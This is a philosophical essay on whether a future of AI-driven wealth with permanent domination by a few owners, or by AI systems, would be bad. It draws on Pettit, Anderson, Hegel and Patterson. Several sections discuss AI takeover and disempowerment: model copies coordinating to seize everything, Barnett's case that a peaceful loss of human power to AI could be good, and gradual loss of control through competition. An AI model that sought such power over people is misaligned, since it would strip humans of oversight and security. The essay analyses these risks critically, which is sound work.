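Alexander accepts that coups by AI executives and rule by a few technology owners are serious concerns, but he denies that they give anyone a reason to start a software company. For an individual, he seems to be right, since someone who turns $1 million into $10 million still has only 0.001% of a trillionaire's fortune and hardly more influence than before. He also thinks that people exaggerate the advantage of working for an AI company. Its employees' main advantage is their shares in the company, and anyone can buy shares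 in Google.

For most people, though, the distribution of wealth matters a great deal. The best case Laine could foresee without deliberate change was a richer, more unequal version of Norway, where everyone lives well but social mobility has ended and children cannot surpass their parents. He thinks moral and political progress has often come from people who started near the bottom and challenged those at the top. If such people could no longer win, a society might keep its mistakes indefinitely, and its richest members would have little reason to notice them.

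### The dispute over *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* became the main test of whether people would accept a future that is rich and permanently unequal. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published it on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized its advice as "slow everything down". In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040, and use the time to make it safe. World output and the average person's real wealth both grow about 200-fold during the 2030s.

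An epilogue describes what happens next. People receive claims to resources in space, which they can trade for assets on earth. The wealthy can therefore buy up other people's galaxies, and the distribution of wealth from before AGI shapes who owns the universe for good. The authors acknowledge this. They present a permanent underclass that is rich by the standards of 2026 as a tolerable cost of an otherwise wonderful outcome. (Critics such as the writer of *On Owning Galaxies* doubt that property rights would survive superintelligence at all, and in case B a claim would be worth only what the AI systems chose to honour.)

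The paper gives serious reasons for accepting this. It argues that massive redistribution of existing wealth is politically out of reach, so a plan that depended on it might never get started. Trade would let people who don't want distant galaxies exchange them for something they do want. Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, would apply everywhere. The paper also raises the concern that if people expected bargaining power to decide who gets what, they would spend the most dangerous years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

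The authors don't regard the details as settled either. One of them has explained that highly capable AI should work out most of these questions, and that in the epilogue they were trying to imagine what the answers might look like. In a supplement, they consider making people wait before selling their claims, though they find even that somewhat paternalistic. They also raise the possibility of handing out 10% of the resources at once, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. According to Alexander, the team kept the subject out of the main text because a discussion of how to auction galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

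Accepting a smaller share can also improve the odds of having a future to share. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing a deal with China in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, writes that he is "100% fine with trading away half the lightcone", meaning half of the universe that humanity could ever reach. On the linear formula, that trade makes sense only if it at least doubles the chance of a good outcome, which it might. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if countries follow the plan, and thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. If the chance of a good outcome rose from 40% to 85%, the trade would be the better bet even for someone who wanted as much of the universe as possible.

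The fullest objection to the epilogue appeared in July 2026. Its author ranks the future in *AI 2040* above at least 95% of the outcomes that seem likely, but argues that inequality in space would mean unequal lifespans rather than unequal luxury. Living and thinking use up negentropy, roughly the energy still available to do work. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one, so a person with one galaxy would have to die about a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand.

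This objection applies linear utility to years of life, and the numbers are so large that they are hard to interpret. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and the sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If people could store that energy without loss, one year of the sun's output would power one body for 4 × 10²⁴ years, and a galaxy has billions of suns. The objection holds only if each year is worth as much after all that time as it is now, or if people use vastly more energy than a human body does. If the value of a life instead grew with the logarithm of its length in years, a life of 4 × 10²⁷ years would be only about an eighth better than one of 4 × 10²⁴ years.

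The same critic's more practical argument seems stronger. Growth has nearly ended deaths from famine and plague in rich countries, but some people there still die because they cannot afford medicine or a home, or because nobody treats a curable illness. A medieval peasant told that her descendants would be a hundred times richer might have concluded that they would lack nothing, since she could not have imagined a liver transplant. Future people on a generous minimum income might likewise be unable to afford treatments that nobody has invented yet. Much would depend on whether those treatments needed anything scarce. If machines could provide them as cheaply as everything else, a small amount of redistribution would be enough.

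The critic also thinks that letting people sell their claims would concentrate ownership quickly, as it did in Russia after communism fell. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. But many of those Russians were short of money, whereas the sellers in *AI 2040* would already be rich.

There might also be too few buyers. Suppose ten billion people each held one claim and would not sell it for less than $1 million. If the rich spent a tenth of the world's present wealth, or $50 trillion, they could buy 50 million claims, 0.5% of the total. Growth would not change that percentage if sellers raised their price in step with it. But at a price of $5,000, the same money would buy every claim. Nobody knows what a galaxy is worth, so people could easily sell for too little. To prevent this, the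 critic would forbid sales or leave most of space for later generations to allocate.

Both sides worry about how people will behave before AGI arrives. Anyone who expects to keep forever whatever they own on that day has a reason to take reckless risks and to oppose safety measures that would delay their gains. The epilogue includes a plan to give 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. If one person in a hundred qualified, each would receive ten times the average share on top of an ordinary claim. The critic expects people who fear permanent inequality to accumulate wealth anyway, and thinks people could easily fake altruism to win the prize. The prize would also appeal mostly to people with scope-sensitive aims, since someone who sees little difference between a planet and half a planet would have no use for ten more shares.

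## Is being dominated bad for people who live comfortably?

In a hypothetical country, every adult receives $200,000 a year from a fund. Ten people own the machines that pay for it, and the same machines guard the country. The owners could stop anyone's payments tomorrow, but they are decent people and have never done so. Strikes are pointless because nobody needs the strikers' work. The country still holds elections, but no government can do anything the owners oppose.

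Almost everyone alive today would be richer if they lived there. Its citizens would still lack security, because the owners could change their minds. They might also lack standing (being treated as equals by the owners) and authorship (a share in deciding what kind of society they live in). A person can have one of these without the others. If nobody could alter the fund, for example, the citizens would have security but still no say in how their country developed.

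### A master who never interferes

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the Princeton philosopher Pettit writes that the Romans used the word *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. A slave with a kindly master might do as he pleased all his life. If freedom meant only that nobody interfered, this slave would be free, which seems absurd. Pettit concludes that freedom requires the absence of domination, not just of interference.

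His modern example is an employer who could fire workers for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time, so they can speak only with the employer's permission.

For Pettit, interference includes removing one of a person's options, penalizing her for choosing it, deceiving her about it, and threatening to do any of these. The ten owners could do all of them. They could stop a critic's payments or make them conditional on her silence, and if their AI systems supplied the news, they could mislead her about what she had to lose.

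He thinks such a power is a serious wrong only when it extends to the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. In his view, people have enough protection if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The citizens of the imagined country fail this "eyeball test" because anyone who wants to criticise the owners has good reason to keep quiet, even if no critic has ever lost a payment.

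If the chance that the owners will cut her payments is 1% a year, there is about a 40% chance that they will do so at some point in the next 50 years. Anyone can accept that this risk is bad for her. Pettit's distinctive claim is that she also has a complaint about the owners' power to cut the payments, however unlikely they are to use it.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny calls this "possibilism". According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks it is odd to complain about how someone might have treated you in a world that does not exist. Pettit replies that a power is a fact about the actual world. The owners' present ability to stop the payments is different from the possibility that somebody will one day gain that ability.

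Pettit's reply shows that the power is real, but it doesn't settle whether the power would be bad if the owners were certain never to use it. Argument probably won't persuade readers who feel no unease about that case. In practice, the citizens could never be certain, because the owners will eventually die or sell, and their successors will have the same power. If nobody can remove a bad owner, the citizens might never be able to correct a single mistake about someone's character.

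On Pettit's account, people are still dominated when the powerful treat them kindly, but an outside check on that power can end the domination. The check does not have to be perfect or take the form of a law, since social norms and the prospect of ostracism are sometimes enough. The citizens would therefore be secure, even without the bargaining power they had as workers, if their payments depended on a law that the owners could not change and the machines guarding the country refused illegal orders.

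### Standing between people

Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, argues that movements for equality have fought hierarchies such as caste, in which people of higher rank could hurt, exclude and command those below them. She says that the many philosophers who have thought of equality as compensating people for bad luck miss this. On her view, two people are equals if each owes the other a justification and neither has to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing.

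In the imagined country, a citizen who wants her street repaired has to hope that the owners take an interest. On Anderson's view, her income does not compensate for this, because "private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression."

But Anderson doesn't object to wealth itself. Once everyone has enough to take part in society as an equal, she finds further gaps in income much less troubling. How large a gap is acceptable depends partly on how easily the rich can turn money into status and influence over elections. If strict rules prevented that, a trillionaire would just own more than other people.

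Full automation is a problem for Anderson's theory. She thinks that taking part in production is central to living as an equal, and that unemployment insurance is a poor substitute. She also defends the claims of low-paid workers partly by pointing out that everyone depends on them. Executives, for example, could not make so many deals if they had to answer their own telephones. This argument fails once machines do the work of low-paid workers.

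Under some theories of justice, full automation could leave nearly everyone with no claim to a share of what is produced. The philosopher Derek Parfit notes in *Equality and Priority* (1997) that theories based on mutual benefit may give a share only to people who help to produce the goods. Anderson's basic guarantee would still apply because it rests on citizenship, but people might find it harder to believe in once they no longer needed each other's work.

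Kolodny thinks the wrong is better described as being inferior to another person than as being exposed to that person's power. As Pettit explains, Kolodny calls this inferiority "subordination". It can arise because one person is in another's power, has less power over third parties than the other does, or gets less respect for no good reason. Unlike domination, it has to show in how people deal with each other, for instance when the weaker person submits or the stronger one welcomes the difference. If the ten owners moved to a distant galaxy and cut off all dealings with people on earth, they would no longer subordinate the citizens, but they would still dominate them as long as they could stop the payments.

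Kolodny accepts that a hierarchy is less objectionable, or even unobjectionable, if it is brief, covers only part of life or is easy to leave. A junior employee may have to obey her manager at work, but she can resign, and they may play in the same football team at the weekend. The owners' superiority has no such limits, since it is permanent and affects every part of life. This may explain the fear of a permanent underclass better than poverty does, since many of the people who feel it are already well off.

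The difference between the two theories matters in case B, where AI systems hold the power. Kolodny thinks that only individual human beings can subordinate one another. Pettit thinks that any agent can dominate, and he counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue goals based on how it represents its surroundings. Capable AI systems would probably qualify. So people in case B might lose their security without becoming anyone's inferiors in Kolodny's sense.

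### Is it enough to have enough?

In *Economic Equality as a Moral Ideal*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that it is morally important for everyone to have enough money. If everyone did, it would not matter morally that some had more. He begins the paper with a joke in which a man is asked how his children are and replies, "Compared to what?" Frankfurt thinks people who care about economic equality make the same mistake of judging how well someone is doing by comparing them with others.

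Frankfurt also thinks that comparison does harm, because people who measure their income against other people's stop asking what they themselves need and care about. He would presumably tell a citizen with $200,000 a year to think about what she wants to do with it instead of thinking about the owners.

This is good advice about money, but it doesn't justify the owners' power. Frankfurt concedes that great wealth can bring exceptional power, and that the rich may use it to improperly influence elections and regulation. He wants the law to prevent this, but in the imagined country no law can. He also accepts that someone who has to compete with others can't work out how much is enough without knowing how much their competitors have.

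Rondel (2016) replies to Frankfurt that egalitarianism is most convincing as a view about social relations, and that Frankfurt mostly attacks it as a view about equal shares. If Rondel is right, Frankfurt and Anderson disagree less than they seem to, because both can accept a large gap in wealth as long as the rich cannot use their wealth to rule others.

A second argument against equality concerns "levelling down", which *Positional Goods and Social Equality* describes as taking benefits from some people without benefiting anyone. Parfit imagines a natural disaster that makes the better off as poor as everyone else. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to call this an improvement in one respect, although it helps nobody. They would have to say the same about blinding everyone who can see. Some philosophers accept this, including Larry Temkin, who agrees that a world where everyone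 is blind would be better in one respect but does not recommend it. Parfit thinks the objection has great force but is not decisive.

He describes an alternative, the Priority View, that avoids the problem. It holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, but only because of their absolute level. Similarly, people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would even if nobody lived lower down. On this view, a rich citizen's complaint that the owners are richer still would count for very little.

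Whether the levelling-down objection applies to the imagined country depends on what the owners lose. Suppose a fire destroyed nine-tenths of their private fortunes but left the fund and their control of the machines as they were. Nobody else would gain, so it is hard to see anything good about the fire. If a new law instead took away the owners' ability to stop the payments, every citizen would gain security.

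Parfit gives reasons to treat power differently from wealth. He notes that inequality can have bad effects, including putting some people "in the power of others". He also thinks the demand for equality is most plausible when it concerns legal and political rights or status. His argument is a good answer to people who object to others simply being richer, but it barely weakens the case for limiting the owners' power.

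### When one person's gain is another's loss

Brighouse and Swift argue that levelling down can sometimes help the people at the bottom even if they receive nothing, because a person's share of a positional good is worth more when others have less of it. The abstract of their paper appears in *More on Positional Goods* (2004). *Priority and Position* quotes their conclusion that growth cannot gradually improve the absolute position of people with less of such a good.

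For example, suppose a citizen sues one of the owners over a rule that would raise her payments by $10,000 a year, and her chance of winning equals her share of what both sides spend on lawyers.

| | She spends | The owner spends | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| Both can spend ten times as much | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| The owner then pulls ahead | $100,000 | $900,000 | 10% |
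| The court caps spending | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |

Growth that benefits both sides equally doesn't change her chances of winning. The cap gives her no money but makes her far more likely to win. Since this is an absolute gain for her, neither Frankfurt nor Parfit has a reason to object, and nobody can dismiss her complaint as envy.

The cap might also reduce her payments, for example by slowing the economy. It raises her chance of winning by 40 percentage points, which is worth $4,000 a year to her on average. She would therefore still come out ahead if her payments fell by $3,000, but would be worse off if they fell by $5,000. Brighouse and Swift accept that an unequal distribution can leave people worse off in one respect but better off overall.

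*Priority and Position* makes this objection and concludes that positional goods give no robust reason for levelling down. The objection seems strongest for goods such as education. An applicant who loses a place at medical school to a better-educated rival may later need the rival's skill as a surgeon. The citizen seems less likely to benefit from the owner's extra lawyers.

In the imagined country, however, a cap would achieve little, because it helps only if the owner has to obey the court. Brighouse and Swift's argument is therefore most useful before power has become extreme, while the people at the top still have to compete under rules they cannot ignore.

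### Having a say in what society becomes

Even full security would leave the citizens living in a society that other people had designed. In *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?* (2025), the political theorist Chiara Cordelli imagines a computer that makes a person's big decisions, such as whether to have children or which career to pursue. The computer is reliable, its reasoning is transparent, and the person could reasonably endorse each decision. Cordelli thinks something would still be wrong, because the person could not see the resulting life as her own work, a condition Cordelli calls alienation.

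Cordelli believes that something similar already happens to whole societies. Investment decisions determine which jobs will exist and whether green energy will replace oil, and capitalism leaves them to markets that nobody controls. She objects that citizens cannot recognise their society as something they made together. She does not call this arrangement domination, since a market has no will.

In case A, the ten owners would make such decisions for everyone else. In case B, if the AI systems were benevolent, all of humanity would be in much the same position as the person with the computer.

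If Cordelli is right about markets, people have less authorship to lose than they may think. A sceptic could add that one voter among 100 million hardly shapes anything today. But authorship can be collective. A resident who fills a few of the thousands of sandbags that hold back a flood can truthfully say "we saved the town", even though the wall would have held without her help.

Some people would gladly hand over the decisions. They can still keep their authorship if they are able to take the decisions back, just as someone who lets an adviser manage her savings remains in charge as long as she can dismiss him. A society that voted to let AI systems plan its economy, and could vote to stop, would be in a similar position. The citizens of the imagined country never chose to hand over the decisions and could not take them back.

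This loss is harder to weigh than the loss of security, which could lead to actual harm. Cordelli relies on an intuition about an imaginary case, and people who would welcome the computer will not share it. Many people would also accept the loss in exchange for a comfortable life. A poor family under a dictatorship already has little authorship or security, so moving to the imagined country would be a great improvement. This example shows that poverty can be worse than domination, but domination may still be harmful.

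### A peaceful loss of power to AI systems

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power to AI systems could be good. He compares it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. Aristocrats lost power relative to everyone else, but the economy was growing, so individual aristocrats did not have to become poorer, and most other people gained.

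Barnett thinks the same could be true of humans and AI systems. Both could gain from trade even if they wanted different things. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally, in which case it would be unfair to consider only what humans lose. He points out that parents let their children grow up and pursue their own goals, and people could treat peaceful, law-abiding AI systems the same way.

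When the aristocrats lost their privileges, however, they became ordinary citizens who could still vote, work and go to court. A closer parallel to the imagined country would be an aristocracy that kept its income but lost every means of influencing the government. Barnett's comparison also depends on whether AI systems have interests. The people who gained from the aristocracy's decline could be happy or suffer, but nobody knows whether AI systems can.

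Critics asked Barnett what humans would have to trade if machines did everything better. He answered that they would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as retired people do. A further objection was that AI systems might earn higher returns and eventually own nearly everything. If humans and AI systems each start with half of the world's capital, and the humans' capital grows by 9% a year and the AI systems' by 10%, the human share drops to 29% after 100 years and to about 0.01% after 1,000 years.

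But human wealth would also grow more than 5,000-fold in the first century. The calculation therefore supports Barnett on machine-made goods, though it counts against him on anything in fixed supply, such as land or political influence.

The more serious doubt is whether the law would protect human property at all. Barnett thinks it could, because every individual is already helpless against the rest of humanity combined, yet most do not live in fear of this, since the law protects them. One critic asked in response whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitats.

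Barnett's point about individuals resembles an argument in the dispute between Pettit and Kolodny. Kolodny objects that if the mere possibility of interference counts as domination, everyone is always dominated, because other people could always join forces against them. Pettit answers that strangers who might one day form a group become an agent with power only when they can act together and know that they can.

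Today's strangers mostly fit that description, but AI systems might not. Thousands of copies of the same model might coordinate easily, which could make them more like a single agent that already had the power to take everything. People also uphold each other's rights partly because they may need the same protection themselves. AI systems would share that motive only if they also depended on laws that protected the weak. Barnett's hope is most plausible if there are many competing AI systems and none of them can safely ignore the law.

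Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He uses "domination" to mean that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Barnett in effect predicts disenfranchisement without incapacitation.

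Bales mostly leaves open how bad each of these would be, but his examples show that it depends on the circumstances. Power over others can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach directs a team that has agreed to it. It also matters who loses power, since a cruel dictator's loss of control is quite different from the end of a democracy. A population that governed itself would have much more to lose than the citizens ruled by the ten owners. If AI systems took over from those owners, the citizens would still have masters, and whether they were better or worse off would depend on how the new masters behaved.

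In another of Bales's examples, humans keep most of the earth's resources and run their own affairs while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans would still shape their own society, but they would have lost their say over nearly everything that happened. Bales does not decide whether this counts as disempowerment. He thinks the answer depends partly on whether the AI civilisation would be morally good, and on whether morality requires vast resources to be used for good ends when that is possible.

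He also separates what would be fair once AI systems exist from whether to create them. If they had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have most of the influence. That would not mean people should welcome this outcome while they can still choose. Barnett's comparison with children is less helpful here, because parents know from long experience roughly what kind of beings they are bringing into the world.

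People might become more secure for a time as they became less important. Bales suggests that AI systems would have the most reason to control people while they still needed human labour or feared human resistance. Much more capable systems might leave people alone, but they would also have one fewer reason to avoid harming them.

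## What is dominance worth when the dominated have no agency left?

The ten owners of the imagined country can take whatever they like from its citizens, who cannot retaliate. Some philosophers have doubted that this position is good even for the owners. They argue that a person who dominates others wants something from them that only free people can give. If so, total victory would disappoint the winner, and people who fear losing their agency might hope that the powerful would stop short of it.

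### The lord and the bondsman

The argument goes back to a few dense pages in G. W. F. Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), which Blunden (2007), in *Hegel and the Master-Servant Dialectic*, reprints with a commentary. Hegel tells a story about two characters who meet for the first time:

1. Each wants recognition, meaning that someone whose judgement he respects acknowledges him as a free and independent person. Neither can supply this for himself, because private certainty of one's own importance proves nothing.
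2. They fight for it. By risking his life, each tries to show that he cares about more than staying alive.
3. If one kills the other, the survivor has gained nothing, since a dead man cannot acknowledge anyone.
4. So the fight has to end with one of them submitting out of fear of death. The winner becomes the lord. The loser becomes his bondsman, and works on things so that the lord can enjoy them.
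5. The lord now has his acknowledgement, but it comes from someone he regards as little better than a thing. Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal". The lord wanted it from an independent person, and he has made the only candidate dependent on him.
6. The bondsman does better in the long run. His work teaches him to restrain his desires, and in the things he makes he discovers that he has a mind of his own.

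Blunden compares the lord to a torturer who realises that his victim has told him only what he wanted to hear. He also thinks the two characters stand for whole communities, such as a conquering people and a conquered one, because no individual is as self-sufficient as the story requires.

In *An Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, the philosopher Alexandre Kojève (1969) writes that human desire is a desire for other people's desire: "I want him to 'recognize' my value as his value." Boucher (1998) summarises his view that human society began when men first risked their lives in a fight for "pure prestige". The winner becomes the loser's master and no longer has to work, but in Kojève's view recognition from a slave is not recognition from a man. *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* quotes him calling mastery "tragic" and "an existential impasse".

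Kojève gave these pages much more weight than they have in Hegel's book, where they describe an early stage that later chapters leave behind. Arthur (1983) notes that Kojève made them central to a quasi-Marxist interpretation. In a draft from 1802–03, Hegel had described a cruder kind of lord, who simply owns a surplus of what the servant needs to live. That lord resembles the ten owners more closely, and nothing suggests that he is disappointed.

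The later part of Hegel's story depends on work, because the lord needs the bondsman's labour and the bondsman comes to know himself through it. In the imagined country, machines do the work, so the owners no longer depend on the citizens' labour, and the citizens lose the consolation of coming to know themselves through it. Only Hegel's claim about recognition still applies.

### Does the lord really fail?

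Scholars still disagree about what is wrong with the lord's position. *What's Wrong with the Master?* sets out two well-known readings, and mastery is self-defeating on both. Stephen Houlgate thinks the lord wanted complete independence but finds that he needs the bondsman's work, and needs a bondsman to be a lord at all. Robert Stern puts more emphasis on the lord realising that the bondsman's acknowledgement is worth little.

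The paper's first objection is that some kinds of dependence are trivial. A man who kicks my bicycle whenever he passes it depends on me for a bicycle to kick, but pointing this out will not trouble him. A lord could be just as untroubled by needing a bondsman in order to be a lord. He depends more seriously on the bondsman's work, but he may not mind that either.

The master may not want recognition, in which case Hegel's argument gives him no reason to stop dominating others. Frantz Fanon, writing about colonial rule, observed that "the master laughs at the consciousness of the slave" and wants work from him. Allen Wood adds that ruling over others increases a person's freedom in the ordinary sense, because he can do more and faces fewer obstacles.

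A lord who does want recognition can look for it from his peers. Robert Brandom compares him to a celebrity who despises his fans and therefore cannot respect himself, since he sees himself only in "a mirror of morons". But two celebrities can be friends while both despising their fans. Wood makes the same point about a privileged race, caste or class whose members respect one another and treat everyone else as nonpersons.

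Jonny Thakkar defends a more modest version of the argument. He concedes that lords may get all the esteem they need from each other. But he thinks a lord cannot have real authority over the bondsman, because such authority requires each to recognise the other. For example, a teacher has it if her pupils accept her corrections, but not if she can only punish them. Thakkar admits that a Hegelian still has to show why anyone should value this authority.

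The paper concludes that the lord is objectionable because he dominates someone, not because he fails to get what he wants. It grants that he can't have an equal relationship with the people he rules, much as Plato thought a tyrant could never experience true friendship. But he may not want one with them, and he may have one with somebody else. This seems right. Hegel identified a real disappointment, but it affects only rulers who want such a relationship with their subjects.

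### Control without power

A second group of arguments concerns what domination is. The German sociologist Simmel treats it as a form of interaction in *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*. A person who wants to dominate enjoys seeing what others do or suffer as the product of his own will, so he has some interest in them. If he were completely indifferent to them and used them as mere means, Simmel thinks he would have no more of a social relation with them than a carpenter has with his bench.

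Simmel believes that subordinates almost always keep some freedom. Even a cruel tyrant's threats only attach a penalty to disobedience, though it may be one that nobody is willing to suffer. Only direct physical force takes the choice away. In his 1896 essay *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology*, Simmel compares absolute subordination to handling a lifeless object and doubts that it ever quite happens among human beings.

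The philosopher Foucault, in *The Subject and Power*, also thinks that power reaches its limit when it reduces the other person to total impotence. He defines a power relation as a way of acting on other people's actions, by inducing them to do something, making it easier or harder, or forbidding it. So "power is exercised only over free subjects, and only insofar as they are free." Foucault considers the chaining of a slave a relation of physical constraint rather than a power relation. *The Subject and Power* also distinguishes power over people from the capacity to use, change or destroy things.

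Suppose a ruler wants to keep people out of a park. If he fines them for entering, they can still go in and pay. If his robots block every gate, he controls where their bodies go. If he could alter their brains so that nobody ever thought of entering, their wills would never conflict with his. Each method gives him more control than the last, but on Foucault's definition only the fine is an exercise of power, because only the fine leaves people a choice.

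The citizens of the imagined country have lost their economic and political agency, but they still choose whom to befriend, what to say and whether to flatter the owners. Both Simmel and Foucault would therefore say that the owners have power over them. Power would become mere control only if a ruler controlled people's bodies or minds directly.

A ruler who could make disobedience impossible would have no need to announce rules, so his subjects would lose a protection they have even under a despot. Simmel notes that when a despot announces a penalty, however horrible, he commits himself to not imposing a worse one. He may break his word, but his subjects at least have a rule to appeal to.

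Control may be worth as much as power to the person who has it. Suppose a chess player's opponent is not allowed to move. She cannot really win at chess, because nobody is playing against her, but if a sponsor has promised a million dollars to whoever takes the other side's king, she will get the money. The lack of a real opponent will bother her only if she came for the game rather than the money.

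### Praise that nobody can refuse

Recognition is the clearest case of a ruler losing something, partly because coerced praise contains little information. If 40 out of 100 citizens sincerely admire an owner's new palace and tell him so, and some of the other 60 dislike it but praise it out of fear, he can't tell which praise is sincere.

| Share of the critics who praise the palace anyway | Citizens who praise it | Share of the praise that is sincere |
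|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 87% |
| 90% | 94 | 43% |
| 100% | 100 | 40% |

As more people become afraid, the owner hears more praise but has less reason to trust it. In the last row, he learns nothing from it about whether people like the palace, because those who hated it would have praised it too.

The owner could try to find out what people really think by spying on them. That might remove the uncertainty, but he would still have to respect their judgement, which is Hegel's other difficulty. He could also give up his power to punish critics, for instance by putting their payments under a law he cannot change. Their admiration would then mean more. Hegel reached a similar conclusion in later work, writing that "I am only truly free when the other is also free."

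This gives some powerful people a selfish reason to leave others independent, but it is unclear how many would act on it. Simmel tells of a German prince who was about to lose an outstanding official to another department and asked his minister whether the man was indispensable. "Entirely so," said the minister. The prince let him go, because he could not use indispensable servants. By contrast, Bismarck said that Emperor William I, whom he served, felt elevated by having a respected and powerful servant. The emperor apparently valued the service of a man with standing of his own, while the prince cared more about safety.

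### Masters who gained honour from slaves

Slavery is the nearest thing in history to a test of Hegel's argument. The sociologist Orlando Patterson compared slave societies from many periods in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982). First Things' *Un-Peculiar Institution* quotes his definition of slavery as the "permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". By natal alienation he means that slaves had no recognised claims on parents, kin or community. Some slaves held privileges and even high office, but Commentary's *The Unfree* stresses that their masters could take these away at any time.

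Patterson found that slaveholders gained a great deal of honour from people they despised, which counts against the idea that mastery is an impasse. The Tupinambá of South America made no economic use of their captives, but kept them, sometimes for as long as fifteen years, as living proof of the captor's courage before eating them. In many African societies, slaves lived much as their masters did, and an ambitious man acquired them mainly because his prestige depended on how many dependants he had.

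Among the early Germanic peoples, a free man who insulted another could expect savage retaliation, but a slave could insult anyone, because nothing he said could injure a free person's honour. Hegel was therefore right that a slave's opinion counted for nothing, but free people didn't need it, because their honour came from one another. The same was true in the American South, where even the poorest free person could take pride in not being a slave, and shared the planters' ideas about honour.

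Masters still wanted something from slaves that they could not get by force. The Roman philosopher Seneca distinguished the service a slave had to perform from the favours he did voluntarily, and Patterson thinks Roman masters expected both. This fits Simmel's view that people who dominate others want a response from them, but it does not show that masters who got no response thought slavery pointless.

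Patterson did find one setting that resembles Hegel's impasse. In the British Caribbean and on the Banda Islands in present-day Indonesia, almost every free person was a master, so there was hardly anyone else to admire them. While the planters lived among their slaves, they gave up any pretence of honour or culture and indulged their appetites. Those who made their fortunes left for Europe, where free people could see how rich they were. Patterson concludes that a slaveholding culture built on honour needs a large free population.

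The imagined country looks more like the Caribbean than Rome, because it has ten owners and nobody else of any standing. For each owner, the other nine may be enough of an audience to make dominance worth having, especially if they are rivals whose opinion he cares about. A few rulers of different countries could likewise compete to impress each other long after their own populations had stopped mattering.

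Rivals might give an owner little credit for ruling people who could never have resisted him. A Tupinambá captive was impressive because he had been a dangerous enemy. But the heirs of Southern planters gained honour from their slaves even though they had defeated nobody. The owners could also compete over palaces, machines or land, and then they would not need the citizens even as trophies.

### Which motives would weaken?

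People seek dominance for many reasons, and only some of them require anything from the people below.

| Motive | What it requires from the dominated | If they lose all agency |
|---|---|---|
| To win their admiration | A free opinion that the ruler respects | The ruler cannot get it |
| To enjoy breaking their will | Resistance | Fades when resistance ends |
| To have them work | Labour or skill | Fades when machines do it more cheaply |
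| To impress other powerful people | At most, visible submission | Lasts as long as there are rivals to impress |
| To be safe from them | Inability to rebel | Easier to achieve |
| To take land, energy or other resources | Inability to object | Easier to achieve |
| To carry out a plan for the world | Usually just that they stay out of the way | Usually easier to achieve |

Hegel, Kojève and Simmel describe the first two motives best, but even these would not always lead a ruler to leave people alone. Simmel says that someone who desires to dominate wants to break another person's inner resistance. A ruler with that desire might leave people a little freedom so that he could go on humiliating them.

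Only some plans for the world depend on other people's agency. A ruler who wants to cover a continent with forest needs nobody's consent once he has enough machines. But a prophet who wants people to adopt his faith freely has the same problem as Hegel's lord, because a conversion he can force is not the kind he wants.

People seize power for security, for resources or to carry out a plan at least as often as they do for recognition. Security and resources have nothing to do with recognition, and neither do most plans. The argument from recognition therefore applies much more to vain rulers than to frightened, greedy or idealistic ones.

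### Why a hollow victory protects nobody

Dominance can become more tempting even as it becomes less satisfying, because it also becomes easier to achieve. Suppose a would-be ruler values the admiration he would get at 30, his safety at 40 and the resources at 30, for a total of 100. If people can strike, vote and fight, he might lose 120 in overcoming them, so he does not try. Once they have lost their agency, their admiration is worth nothing to him and the total falls to 70. But if he would now lose only 10 in subduing them, he comes out 60 ahead.

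The disappointment would also come too late to prevent the domination. Hegel's lord learns what his victory is worth only after he has won it, when the bondsman already depends on him. If he regretted his victory, he could set the bondsman free, but he could just as easily keep him and seek recognition from someone whose recognition he values more.

A ruler who no longer wants anything from people may be more dangerous than one who does. Patterson argues that slaves longed for dignity and freedom, and that masters in all but a handful of slave societies exploited this by promising them release. The promise motivated slaves better than the whip did, but it also meant that masters had to free some of them. Masters made this bargain because they needed willing workers, and a ruler with machines would not need to make it. In case B, AI systems might never have wanted recognition from people,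 so victory could not disappoint them.

Patterson's Caribbean planters came closest to Hegel's hollow victory, but neither their self-indulgence nor their departure for Europe did anything for the slaves.

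## Would the winners keep their power?

Unlike Hegel's lord, who remains the lord even if he is disappointed, people who come out on top before full automation might lose their position. To stay ahead of each other, they may have to let AI systems run their companies, command their armies and make their decisions, until they govern nothing, like the child king with his regents. Case A would then be a stage on the way to case B.

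### Losing control without a takeover

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how humanity as a whole could lose control without any machine trying to seize power. They argue that directors and presidents, like workers and voters, lose their leverage once a society can function without them.

Competition is the main threat to the winners' power. Suppose the directors of a shipping company take a week to read each large contract before signing it, while a rival lets its AI systems sign within a minute. Customers go to the rival. The directors can copy the rival or go out of business, and in both cases people stop making the decisions, even if nobody intended that.

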